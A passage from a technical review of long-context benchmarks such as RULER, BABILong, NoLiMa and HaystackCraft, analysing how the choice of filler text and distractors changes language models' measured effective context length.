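| MiMo-v2-Flash | 8% | 4% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 68% | 30% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 56% | 34% | 82% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 76% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96% | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 60% | 96% |
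| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 64% | 98% |

Three of the four newer models scored almost perfectly when the filler was solved problems, but all four lost accuracy when it was bare questions. The exact figures are uncertain, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76% on the bare-question test and 90% when the experimenters repeated it with other random choices.

Eight of the nine models did worse when the filler was bare questions than when it was solved problems. Zhang and colleagues rank solved problems as the filler most similar to the target and bare questions as less similar. For this task, though, bare questions are the closer match, because the target is also a question without a solution. Its form doesn't distinguish it from the bare questions, but among solved problems it is the only one without a solution.

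This makes it unclear what the low scores measure. If a prompt contains hundreds of open questions and doesn't say which one to answer, answering the last one is reasonable. Two further tests at 8K fit this reading. When the experimenters put a second copy of the target at the end of the input, all nine models scored within 4 points of their results with the target only at the end. When both copies were in the middle, Kimi k2.5's score rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%, perhaps because the repetition made the question stand out. Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain the failures by position, but concede that interference from other questions could describe them as well.

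The wrong answers also suggest interference. Across the original five models and both maths fillers, 76% of wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems when the target was in the middle. Only 22% did when the target was at the end, which is about what chance would produce, since most answers are small whole numbers.

In a smaller test with multiple-choice science questions, filler made of bare science questions lowered accuracy at 8K even though the target question came last. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% without filler to 46%, MiMo-v2-Flash from 100% to 54% and GLM-4.7-FlashX from 96% to 68%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models confused the format of the target with that of the questions before it.

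The choice among these fillers can determine whether a model has a measurable context length. With the target in the middle and a threshold of 80%, MiMo-v2-Flash has an effective length of 8K among solved problems and at least 64K in neutral prose. Among bare questions, it scores 22% at 8K, 76% at 32K and 4% at 64K, and stays below the threshold at every length tested.

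## Scores with easy and hard filler in RULER and BABILong

RULER and BABILong, two benchmarks from 2024, measure context length by padding short tasks. Three of RULER's 13 tasks place the same kind of evidence in three different haystacks, so readers can compare fillers within one benchmark.

### One question in three haystacks

In these tasks, the evidence links a word to a number. *Expansion Span* (2024), which describes RULER's settings, gives "spiritual-oven" as an example of such a word, and the numbers have seven digits. The prompt first tells the model to memorize the magic numbers hidden in the text because a quiz will follow. It ends with the question "What is the special magic number for {word} mentioned in the provided text?" and the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to add the number. The text in between depends on the task:

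| Haystack | Text between the instruction and the question |
|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | The grass is green. The sky is blue. [and so on] One of the special magic numbers for {word} is: {number}. [more grass and sky] |
| Essays | [Paul Graham's essays] One of the special magic numbers for {word} is: {number}. [more essays] |
| Needles | One of the special magic numbers for {word 1} is: {number 1}. [many more such lines, including the one for {word}] |

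Hsieh and colleagues ran 500 examples per task at each length and counted an answer as right if it contained the number.

### Effective length with each filler

Most of the 17 models in RULER's main comparison scored above 90% with both repeated sentences and essays, up to their claimed length or 128K, the longest input tested. Some did worse with essays. At 128K, Qwen2-72B scored 96.6% with repeated sentences and 56.4% with essays, and Phi3-medium scored 88.0% and 73.8%. If the 85.6% threshold that RULER uses for its average is applied to these scores, both models have an effective length of 64K with essays and at least 128K with repeated sentences.

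Using a haystack of needles as the filler makes a much larger difference. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) describes a way to extend the context of three Llama models to a million tokens and gives their scores on every RULER task. The table uses the same 85.6% threshold.

| Model and filler | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
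| 1B, repeated sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 512K |
| 1B, essays | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 90% | At least 1M |
| 1B, needles | 90.6% | 40.2% | 8.4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 4K |
| 3B, repeated sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 512K |
| 3B, essays | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | At least 1M |
| 3B, needles | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 93% | 78% | 42% | 0% | 128K |
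| 8B, repeated sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | At least 1M |
| 8B, essays | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | At least 1M |
| 8B, needles | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 77% | 512K |

With essays as filler, the 1B model's effective length is at least 250 times what it is with needles as filler. The factor is at least 8 for the 3B model and at least 2 for the 8B model. All three models pass at a million tokens with essays, so a tester who used only essays would find no difference between them.

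Conflicting statements exaggerated the harm in Liu's test, but they can't explain much of this gap. If many needles had given a different number for the same word, the 8B model could not have scored 98% with needles at 256K.

Contrary to expectation, repeated sentences are sometimes harder than essays, the other neutral filler. At a million tokens, the 3B model scored 60% with repeated sentences and 98% with essays, a gap too wide to be chance even with only 100 examples. Another RULER task, variable tracking, also uses repeated sentences, and the 1B and 3B models scored 0% on it at that length. A short passage repeated tens of thousands of times may be so unlike ordinary text that it causes failures of its own.

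Some newer small models show the same gap between essay and needle filler, but others do not at the lengths tested. In *Double-P* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 100% at 64K with both easy fillers but 76.5% with needles, so its effective length is at least 64K with the easy fillers and 32K with needles. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99% with needles at 64K. On a harder version of RULER, in which long random identifiers replace both the words and the numbers, Qwen3-8B scored 31% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.5%.

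### How Yi-34B went wrong

Hsieh and colleagues studied Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed context length of 200K, in more detail, using inputs of up to 256K. It was almost perfect with repeated sentences or essays as filler. Its accuracy fell steadily as they added needles for other words to the essays, and it dropped by about 40 points at 256K when needles filled the whole input.

The wrong answers were numbers that belonged to other words. When needles filled the input, these numbers often came from lines close to the right one. Hsieh and colleagues infer that the model finds roughly the right region but can't pick out the exact line. With essays as filler, finding the region is enough because it contains only one magic number.

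The 40-point drop occurred beyond Yi's claimed length, so the harm may be smaller at lengths the model was built for. But a test with essays as filler would not have revealed any problem at that longer length.

### What the average of 13 tasks measures

RULER's best-known result is each model's effective length, the longest context at which its average score over all 13 tasks passes 85.6%, Llama2-7B's score at 4K. All 17 models have a claimed context length of at least 32K, but only ten pass the threshold at 32K. The table compares each model's effective length with the one calculated from essay filler alone, using the same threshold.

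| Model | Claimed length | Essays only | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | At least 128K | At least 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | At least 128K | 64K |
| Yi-34B | 200K | At least 128K | 32K |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | At least 128K | 32K |
| Qwen2-72B | 128K | 64K | 32K |
| LWM-7B | 1M | At least 128K | Below 4K |

Much of the gap between the last two columns has causes other than harder filler. Yi-34B's average fell from 87.5% at 32K to 83.2% at 64K, and about 60% of that drop came from two tasks that ask for the most frequent words in the input. If Yi had kept its 32K scores on those two tasks, its average at 64K would have been 85.8%, and its effective length would have doubled to 64K.

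The word-counting tasks have no filler in the usual sense, because the model has to count every word. Yi also failed one of them for a reason unrelated to counting, since over 80% of its output at 128K was copied from a worked example in the prompt.

Seven of the 13 tasks use repeated sentences or essays as filler: the three that hide a single needle, three that add a few more needles to essays, and variable tracking. Two fill the context with needles alone. The two question-answering tasks surround the relevant paragraphs with random paragraphs in the same format from the same dataset. The scores in *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* can be used to calculate an effective length for each group, again with a threshold of 85.6%.

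| Tasks in the average | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with repeated sentences or essays | 32K | 256K | At least 1M |
| Two filled with needles | Below 4K | 16K | 128K |
| Two on word counts, two on question answering | Below 4K | Below 4K | Below 4K |
| All 13 | Below 4K | 16K | 32K |
| All except the seven with easy filler | Below 4K | Below 4K | 4K |

Easy filler inflates the average. Without those seven tasks, the 8B model's effective length drops from 32K to 4K. But the word-counting and question-answering tasks lower the average for reasons that have little to do with length. The 8B model answers only 54% of the HotpotQA questions correctly even at 4K. Its overall effective length of 32K therefore comes from averaging scores across groups of tasks whose own effective lengths range from below 4K to at least 1M, and it is a poor estimate for any of them.

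The headline figure also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 85.6% to 80% would double the effective lengths of GPT-4, Yi-34B and Llama-3.1-8B. Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER as a convenient check on behavior and recommend that testers prefer more realistic tasks. They did little testing of how prompt wording affects scores. *RAT* (2025), a paper on a faster model design, reports that the prompt's line announcing a quiz can cause failures even in models with full attention, especially in tasks with many needles.

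### Models that compress what they read

The choice of filler can matter even more for models that don't keep every token available. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. Since the question comes last, the model has to store the evidence before the input indicates which fact it will need.

Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences*, ran RULER on several small models of this kind and on ordinary transformers. These are the effective lengths at 85.6% for three of them, with inputs from 1K to 16K:

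| Model | Repeated sentences | Essays | Needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV, recurrent, 3B | 8K | 2K | Below 1K |
| RecurrentGemma, part recurrent, 2B | 2K | 2K | 2K |
| Sheared-LLaMA, transformer, 2.7B | 4K | 4K | 2K |

RWKV's results may be because repeated sentences add almost nothing new to its memory, essays gradually displace the evidence, and filler made of needles gives it no basis for choosing which needles to keep. Mamba2, another recurrent model, never reached the threshold, but at 4K it scored 60% with repeated sentences and 0% with essays. Huang concludes that Mamba2 can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on only when the filler repeats.

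RecurrentGemma seems to be limited by the needle's distance from the end of the input rather than by the filler. In another of Huang's tests, with inputs twice as long as those it was trained on, the model found nearly every needle in the second half of the input and none in the first 40%.

The ranking of models can change with the filler. *FreeSolo* (2026) compared models whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Raven kept strong recall when the filler was repeated sentences, but one of the paper's own models did better than Raven when the filler was essays.

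Transformers can acquire the same weakness when engineers compress their memory. To save memory and time, some methods discard part of the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier tokens, or read only part of them. *LOCKS* (2026) tested several such methods on Llama-3.1-8B at 16K, where the unmodified model scored 100% in all three haystacks. At the tightest memory limit, these two methods gave very different results:

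| Method | Repeated sentences | Essays | Needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quest | 100% | 74% | 12% |
| KVzip | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The compression method KVzip scored 0% on all seven needle tasks that used essays or needles as filler. It still scored 88.4% on variable tracking, where the filler is repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. An engineer who tested only with those sentences would have concluded that the compression did not reduce accuracy.

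More recent designs do better, but their scores still vary with the filler. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) added an external memory to two models. Single-needle scores stayed near 100% in most cases. On Mistral-7B at 32K, however, the needle-filled tasks were among those that lost the most compared with full attention. On Llama-3.1-8B at 128K, the memory scored higher than full attention on the needle-filled task with words and numbers, but a few points lower on the one with random identifiers.

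Evidence that stands out from the filler is easier for a transformer to find, but a model that compresses its context may discard it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) found that full attention far outperformed the paper's own compressing method on RULER's single-needle tasks. It explains that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as the needle.

### Facts hidden in novels

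In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) used a single kind of filler but made the task harder. They started with bAbI, a set of 20 simple reasoning tasks about people and objects. One fact might be "Mary traveled to the office," and the question might be "Where is Mary?" They scattered the facts among sentences from a book in the PG-19 collection, adding more of the book in its original order until the input reached the target length.

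The first three tasks differ in how many facts the model has to combine:

| Task | Facts in the input | Facts needed | Median accuracy without filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 2 to 10 | 1 | 99% |
| QA2 | 2 to 68 | 2 | 64% |
| QA3 | 4 to 320 | 3 | 38% |

Kuratov and colleagues count accuracy above 85% as satisfactory. On QA1, most models met this standard only up to 4K tokens. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B met it up to 16K, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen-2.5 model up to 64K. On QA2, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met the standard without filler, and no model met it with filler. On QA3, the best scores were below 80%.

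BABILong concludes that popular models effectively use only 10% to 20% of their context, but the results behind this often-quoted figure vary widely. It reports that models used between 5% and 50% of their context on QA1 alone, and no model has an effective length on QA2 under the 85% standard. The percentage also depends on the claimed length. An effective length of 64K is half the context of a model that claims 128K, but only about 6% of the million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro claims.

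The filler itself should be easy to set aside. Kuratov and colleagues point out that the facts are short and similar to each other, and that a few examples in the prompt help the model tell them apart from the book. The difficulty lies in what the model has to do with them:

- Other facts compete with the relevant one. If Mary went to the kitchen before she went to the office, the earlier fact gives a different answer to "Where is Mary?"
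- Order matters, because the latest move determines where Mary is.
- Some facts don't mention the object in the question. To find the milk, a model has to connect "Mary got the milk there" with "Mary travelled to the hallway."

The number of facts stays the same as the input grows, so these difficulties explain why the tasks are hard without filler but not why scores fall with length. Scores probably fall because small losses in retrieval add up. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three facts for a QA3 question only 86% of the time. If it misses Mary's last move, the previous one leads to a plausible wrong answer. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that even repeated sentences lower accuracy when the input also contains hard passages.

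Retrieving the relevant facts first doesn't solve the problem. When Kuratov and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the sentences a search had retrieved, it answered about 60% of QA1 questions correctly at any length. On QA2 and QA3, accuracy with retrieval fell below random guessing, because the search ignored the order of the facts and missed those that didn't resemble the question. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models also did better on a BABILong subset with the full text than with search results, although the margins of error overlapped.

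Training on the task, by contrast, almost removes the effect of length. After Kuratov and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on 1,000 QA1 examples, both models scored nearly the same at every length they could accept. A recurrent model with 137 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 16K tokens, answered QA1 questions in inputs of up to 50 million tokens.

That record depends heavily on the filler. The facts in bAbI use a small set of names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can learn to recognize those words and ignore the rest. A model with a compressed memory does much worse without that training. In *STILL* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a 256-token memory scored 100% on QA1 without filler and 10% at 4K tokens.

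Kuratov and colleagues also compared both benchmarks with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with short inputs. Across models, the correlation with MMLU scores was 0.91 for RULER's scores at 64K but only 0.46 for BABILong's. They take this as a sign that BABILong is better at detecting differences in how models handle long inputs. RULER's high correlation also fits the breakdown of its average score, which depends heavily on tasks that are hard even at 4K.

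### Scores since 2024

Most of the models in these comparisons are now obsolete, but developers still use RULER. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on a new model, includes all 13 tasks from 4K to 128K. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)*, a leaderboard with results from February 2026, gives these averages:

| Model | 128K | 512K | 1M | Effective length at 85.6% |
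|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 96.0% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 512K |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.9% | 90.9% | 84.5% | 512K |
| MiniCPM-SALA, 9B | 89.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 1M |
| Qwen3-30B | 89.1% | 78.4% | 72.8% | 128K |

Qwen3-Next-80B has the best score at 128K, but the much smaller MiniCPM-SALA has the longest effective length because its score falls more slowly, to 81.6% at 2M. These scores are averages over tasks with different fillers, so they don't show how well any of the models would do when the filler consists only of needles.

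Small models still lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. In *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 96.5% at 4K to 87.8% at 32K.

*Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, reports scores on single tasks for commercial models. A Gemini model got all 50 questions right at both 8K and 16K when the haystack was all random identifiers. A Claude model scored 76% at 8K and 74% at 16K on the HotpotQA task. That score hardly changed with length, so the errors probably come mostly from the questions or the scoring rather than the filler.

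It is less clear whether BABILong is saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong*, a database page with answers from 83 models or model versions, marks it as saturated. But Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped substantially on two-fact questions in Arjmandi's tests, which suggests that the harder tasks are not saturated.

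## Benchmarks whose filler resembles the answer

The novels in BABILong and most of the haystacks in RULER look nothing like the facts hidden in them, which can help a model find those facts. RULER's all-needle task removes this clue, as does MRCR, a test that developers often report. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do the same with richer material, filling the input with the kind of text that holds the evidence so that a model can't discard the filler by its style or topic.

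Filler that resembles the evidence may also answer the question, or it may contradict the evidence, as the extra codes for the river did in Liu's test. The reliability of the scores depends on how well the tester rules out both problems.

### Filler with a proof attached

Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, ruled it out with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. Each input is a numbered list of simple English sentences, and each sentence has a matching formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and their relations. The model also receives a hypothesis and has to name the lines that contradict it. In a small example, the lines are "Everyone who is happy is rich", "Mary is happy" and "Nina is rich", and the hypothesis is that Mary is not rich. The first two lines together contradict the hypothesis, and the third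 is a distractor.

Sileo built the long inputs in four steps:

1. Generate many sets of 32 sentences from a limited stock of names and properties, so that the same people keep turning up.
2. Join two sets and let the prover look for a contradiction. If it finds one, delete a sentence involved in it and try again until the joined set is consistent. Repeated joining produces sets of up to 4,096 sentences.
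3. Find a hypothesis that contradicts the set, and list the sentences that the prover used to show this.
4. Remove each listed sentence in turn from the full set and run the prover again. If the contradiction survives any of these removals, discard the example.

The last step guarantees that each remaining example has exactly one right answer. The listed sentences are enough to contradict the hypothesis, and any contradiction needs all of them, so no distractor can replace one. Sileo made the shorter inputs by deleting distractors at random. The guarantee holds at every length because deleting sentences from a consistent set can't create a contradiction. It covers only the formulas, though, so an ambiguous English sentence could still mislead a reader.

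Sileo tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on lists of 8 to 2,048 sentences, with 200 examples per setting. The longest lists came to about 25,000 tokens. All the models had near-perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores at 32,000 tokens or more, but on these lists their performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences (roughly 1,600 tokens). When the evidence was two lines, no model scored above 20% at 1,024 sentences. The score is the number of correct lines the model names, divided by the number of distinct lines in its answer and the correct answer combined. A model that always named one correct line and one wrong one would have scored 33%.

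Filler alone can't explain the twentyfold gap between 1,600 and 32,000 tokens, because finding a contradiction is harder than finding a needle. Sileo therefore ran the same problems with random sentences from Paul Graham's essays in place of the logical distractors. Even with one line of evidence, the type of distractor made a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better than the other models among logical distractors, an advantage that a test using only the essays would have missed. The two versions had the same number of sentences, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The logical sentences average about 12 tokens and Graham's are probably longer, so the comparison may understate the effect.

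The task still wasn't trivial when the filler was essays. For example, given the hypothesis that Jewell often travels domestically, Gemini 1.5 Flash missed the line that contradicted it and chose an essay sentence about opening a can of worms. When Sileo hid the hypothesis among the other lines, the model had to find sentences that contradicted each other, which was hard with either filler.

Some of the decline with logical distractors occurs because the model has more combinations to search, rather than because it fails to ignore irrelevant text. If two lines together contradict the hypothesis, a list of 128 lines contains 8,128 possible pairs and a list of 2,048 contains about 2.1 million. The model can rule out most pairs by the names in them, but the number left still grows. When the filler is essays, the input contains the same few logical lines at any length. Testers adopted padding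 to keep the problem constant as the input grows, but the problem is only partly constant when the filler is made from the same material as the evidence.

The models date from 2024 and were prompted to answer without explanation. In Sileo's early trials, letting them reason first made no drastic difference, but none of them was trained to reason at length. The 128-sentence figure is therefore a poor guide to current models.

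### Biographies among biographies

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids conflicts more simply, by giving every person in the input a different name. Both the evidence and the filler are invented biographies, each with six sentences that give the person's birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, degree subject and city of work. In the basic version, every sentence repeats the full name, as in "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." The question asks for one such fact.

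An input of 128K tokens holds about 1,250 biographies, each with a hobby. The names combine 100 first, 100 middle and 100 last names, so about a dozen people share any given first name and the model has to match the rest of the name. Harder versions vary the wording, or put each biography in the first person so that the name appears only at the start. Others ask for several facts at once, for the difference between two people's ages, or for any two people whose ages differ by a given number of years.

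Yang and colleagues tested 18 models at lengths from 2K to 128K, with 800 questions per test set. At 2K, nearly all were close to perfect on every task except the search for a given age difference, so most of the losses at longer lengths come from adding biographies. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows scored over 85% on the retrieval tasks, but no model scored above 66.5% on the reasoning tasks. In the age-difference search, no model exceeded 30% at 128K, even though a longer input contains more correct pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's scores dropped sharply between 64K and 128K, although its developer claims a context length of 128K.

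The effect of the filler was measured by placing the same evidence among biographies and among Paul Graham's essays. Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the best model for this comparison, did 7.9% worse with the biographies when it had one fact to find. On harder retrieval tasks, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%.

The gap grows partly because a question about several facts is scored as correct only if the model gets all of them. Suppose a model finds every fact among essays and 92.1% of them among biographies, with independent errors. Among biographies, it would answer 66% of five-fact questions and 44% of ten-fact questions correctly, which makes gaps of 34% and 56%. Biographies would appear to do more harm as the number of facts increased, even though the difficulty of finding each fact had not changed. A gap of 88.9% is larger than this effect explains, so the model probably also found each fact less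 reliably when it had to look for many.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to incoherence. They argue that a biography stands out in an essay and that the model uses this as a shortcut. But replacing essays with biographies also adds hundreds of competing hobbies and birth dates. Another of their experiments separates these two changes by keeping the length and task fixed and varying the density of distractors. They define density as the probability that another biography states the kind of fact the question asks about. At low density, the input still consists entirely of biographies, but if the question asks for an age, few of the others mention one.

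Qwen2.5-7B-1M's accuracy fell steadily as the density of competing facts rose, and it fell more when the model had to calculate an age difference than when it had to find a fact in a first-person biography. Since the style of the text stayed the same, the competing facts must have caused some of the drop. This agrees with Levy and colleagues and with Hengle and colleagues, who found that filler of the same type as the evidence reduced accuracy only a little when it contained nothing the model could mistake for the answer. The density test covers only one model and two tasks.

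The benchmark also showed that some models, including InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, found birth dates more reliably than hobbies or cities. Passkey tests and RULER's standard needle tasks use a number as the evidence, so they may overstate how well such models retrieve information, regardless of the filler.

Across 12 models at 128K, scores on the biographies correlated at 0.85 with scores on HELMET, a collection of more realistic long-context tasks, and at 0.56 with scores on RULER. This suggests that the biographies come closer to real use than RULER does. But the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their filler, and with only 12 models the correlations are imprecise.

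### Distractors chosen by search

People more often give a model search results than a thousand biographies from one template. Search results resemble the evidence because a search engine picked them for the same question. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses such results as filler in a benchmark called HaystackCraft. It has 500 questions, four-fifths of which require combining two to four Wikipedia articles. One asks for the nickname of the state where John Kerry's running mate was a senator. The input contains the articles needed for the answer, and the highest-ranked other articles from all of English Wikipedia fill the remaining space.

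The benchmark ranks the articles with BM25 keyword search, an embedding model, and a combination of the two. It has no version with random articles, so it can't separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of length, but it does allow a comparison between two kinds of hard filler at the same length. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

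| Model | No filler | 32K, keyword search | 32K, embedding search | 128K, keyword search | 128K, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 46.2 | 44.7 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 30.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

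At 128K, all 12 models that Li and colleagues tested scored lower with filler articles from embedding search than with those from keyword search, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Even these small differences can change a measured length. At a threshold of 85% of the score without filler, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B have an effective length of 32K with keyword search and 16K with embedding search.

Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all pass at 128K with either filler. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 7 points at that length with embedding search in a smaller test of 100 questions. Filler that a search engine ranks as relevant doesn't by itself give every model a short effective length.

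Two features of the design may inflate the models' scores. When choosing the filler, Li and colleagues excluded only the articles marked as evidence, so the filler could include another article that states the same fact. The models also answered some questions correctly without any articles, using what they had learned in training.

The order of the articles can matter more than how they were chosen. Li and colleagues presented them in the search engine's ranked order and in three random orders. At 128K with embedding search, Gemma-3-27B scored 49.0 with the articles in ranked order and averaged 34.7 with the same articles in random order. That 14-point gap is five times the gap between its scores with the two search methods.

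Order also complicates one of their main conclusions. They reranked the search results with personalized PageRank, a method that follows links outward from the top results and favors the articles it reaches most often. With the combined search, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's score at 128K from 25.1 to 36.2, or 44%. They conclude that reranking removes the more harmful distractors, but it also moves the evidence up the ranking, and therefore towards the start of the input. In random order the same reranking raised the score only from 28.8 to 33.2, or 15%, so most of the gain in ranked order probably came from the position of the evidence.

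In a further test, the models had to rewrite the question and search again before answering, which lowered even strong models' scores. The largest drop, GPT-5 mini's, had little to do with filler. Without any distractors, its score fell from 79.9 when it answered at once to 39.6 after three rounds. With 128K tokens of articles from embedding search, it scored 37.9 after three rounds. In one case it rewrote a question about a musician's country of citizenship as a yes-or-no question and then answered "Yes".

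In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model to find the documents most similar to the evidence for each question, and a language model to compare those documents with the question and its answer. They discarded the question if a document contradicted the answer. If a document supported the answer, they added it to the evidence, and if it was similar but did not help answer the question, they kept it as a distractor. Of 882 candidate questions, 483 remained.

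The documents come from a collection of 326 million tokens. On the full collection, Lin and colleagues tested only retrievers, the programs that pick documents for a model to read. The best one placed 93% of the needed documents in its top ten when the collection held 64,000 tokens and 68% when it held 326 million. For questions that needed several documents, it found all of them 80% of the time in the small collection and 30% in the full one.

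A retriever of this kind scores each document separately, so a larger collection affects it only by adding competing documents. The decline shows how much those documents hurt retrieval when the collection grows 5,000-fold, but it can't show how well a language model handles a long input.

The language models read up to a million tokens, and another model graded their answers from 0 to 5:

| Model | 64K | 256K | 1M |
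|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.48 | 3.40 | 3.25 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.45 | 3.36 | 3.01 |

All four kept at least 87% of their 64K grade at a million tokens. Most of the shortfall in their million-token grades was already present at 64K.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is telling similar documents apart, rather than length alone. They write that scores fall as interference increases even at constant length, but their experiments don't separate the two effects, because each larger collection contains both more text and more competing documents, and no version uses neutral filler. The text they added to reach a million tokens is also a random sample of the collection, rather than documents selected for their close resemblance to the answer. The collection draws on nine existing benchmarks,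 including RULER and BABILong, so some of the added text may itself be padding.

### When the question shares no words with the evidence

A question in the biography benchmark contains a full name, and the model can search the input for it. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this kind of help but keeps the filler easy, using text from books. The evidence might be that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The question and the evidence share no distinctive word (a literal match), so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

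They also searched the books for words close in meaning to the questions' keywords and removed the text around any that might distract a model. They then had a language model flag passages that might suggest a different answer, and checked the flagged passages by hand. If easy filler were enough for a long effective length, models should have done well.

| Model | Claimed length | Short inputs | 4K | 16K | 32K | Effective length |
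|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 97.0% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 16K |
| GPT-4o | 128K | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.6% | 69.7% | 8K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128K | 97.3% | 81.5% | 59.5% | 42.7% | 2K |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128K | 94.7% | 74.5% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 2K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2M | 92.6% | 75.4% | 55.5% | 48.2% | 2K |

The threshold for effective length is 85% of a model's score on short inputs. At 32K tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main comparison scored less than half their short-input scores. GPT-4.1, which came out later, has a longer effective length, but it is still less than a fiftieth of the model's claimed length.

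These results suggest that models may instead score high on needle tests because the question repeats the evidence's words, and that the filler may matter less than it seems. Modarressi and colleagues tested this by restoring the shared words, asking directly, for example, who lives next to the Semper Opera House. With the same filler, Llama 3.3 70B answered almost every question correctly at 32K. Its effective length with direct questions is therefore at least 32K, at least 16 times its usual figure on this benchmark.

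A direct question also removes the need to know where the opera house is, so the difference could come from that extra reasoning step. Another version of the test keeps the step by asking the same question about Dresden, but adds a list of possible answers. The list includes the right character's name, which gives the model a word to look for. Scores at 32K rose a great deal, by more than easier guessing could explain. Hong and colleagues' needle tests, which require no outside knowledge, also suggest that shared wording helps, since accuracy fell faster when the evidence was worded less like the question.

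The two explanations are compatible, because both involve narrowing the evidence's margin over the filler in the softmax. Filler that resembles the evidence gets a higher score, while asking the question in different words lowers the evidence's score. In the earlier example, 125 tokens of evidence among 128,000 tokens of easy filler had a margin of 8.3 and received 80% of the attention. If removing the shared words lowered the evidence's score by 3 points, a figure invented for illustration, the evidence would receive only 16%. Ordinary book text would then receive most of the attention, even though it doesn't resemble the evidence.

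Easy filler inflates the measured context length most when the question also repeats words from the evidence, as it does in the passkey test, Kamradt's test and RULER's needle tasks. Removing the shared words can shorten the measured length even if the filler stays the same.

Modarressi and colleagues also tried putting the question's keyword in the filler. They inserted one sentence that mentioned a newspaper article about the keyword, such as Dresden. The sentence names no character, so it can't be the answer, and it adds almost nothing to the length. GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K, and Llama 3.3 70B did even worse. The inserted sentence shares a keyword with the question but doesn't resemble the evidence in subject or format. The shared keyword was enough to make it a hard distractor when the evidence didn't match the question's wording.

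## What developers report for released models

Most users learn how much text a model can handle from its developer. Kamradt's tests of November 2023, which used essays as filler, were an early public measure of long-context ability, and Claude 2.1 did poorly on them. Anthropic replied in December that the model tended not to answer from a single sentence unrelated to the surrounding text. When Anthropic made the model begin its answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", its score rose from 27% to 98%.

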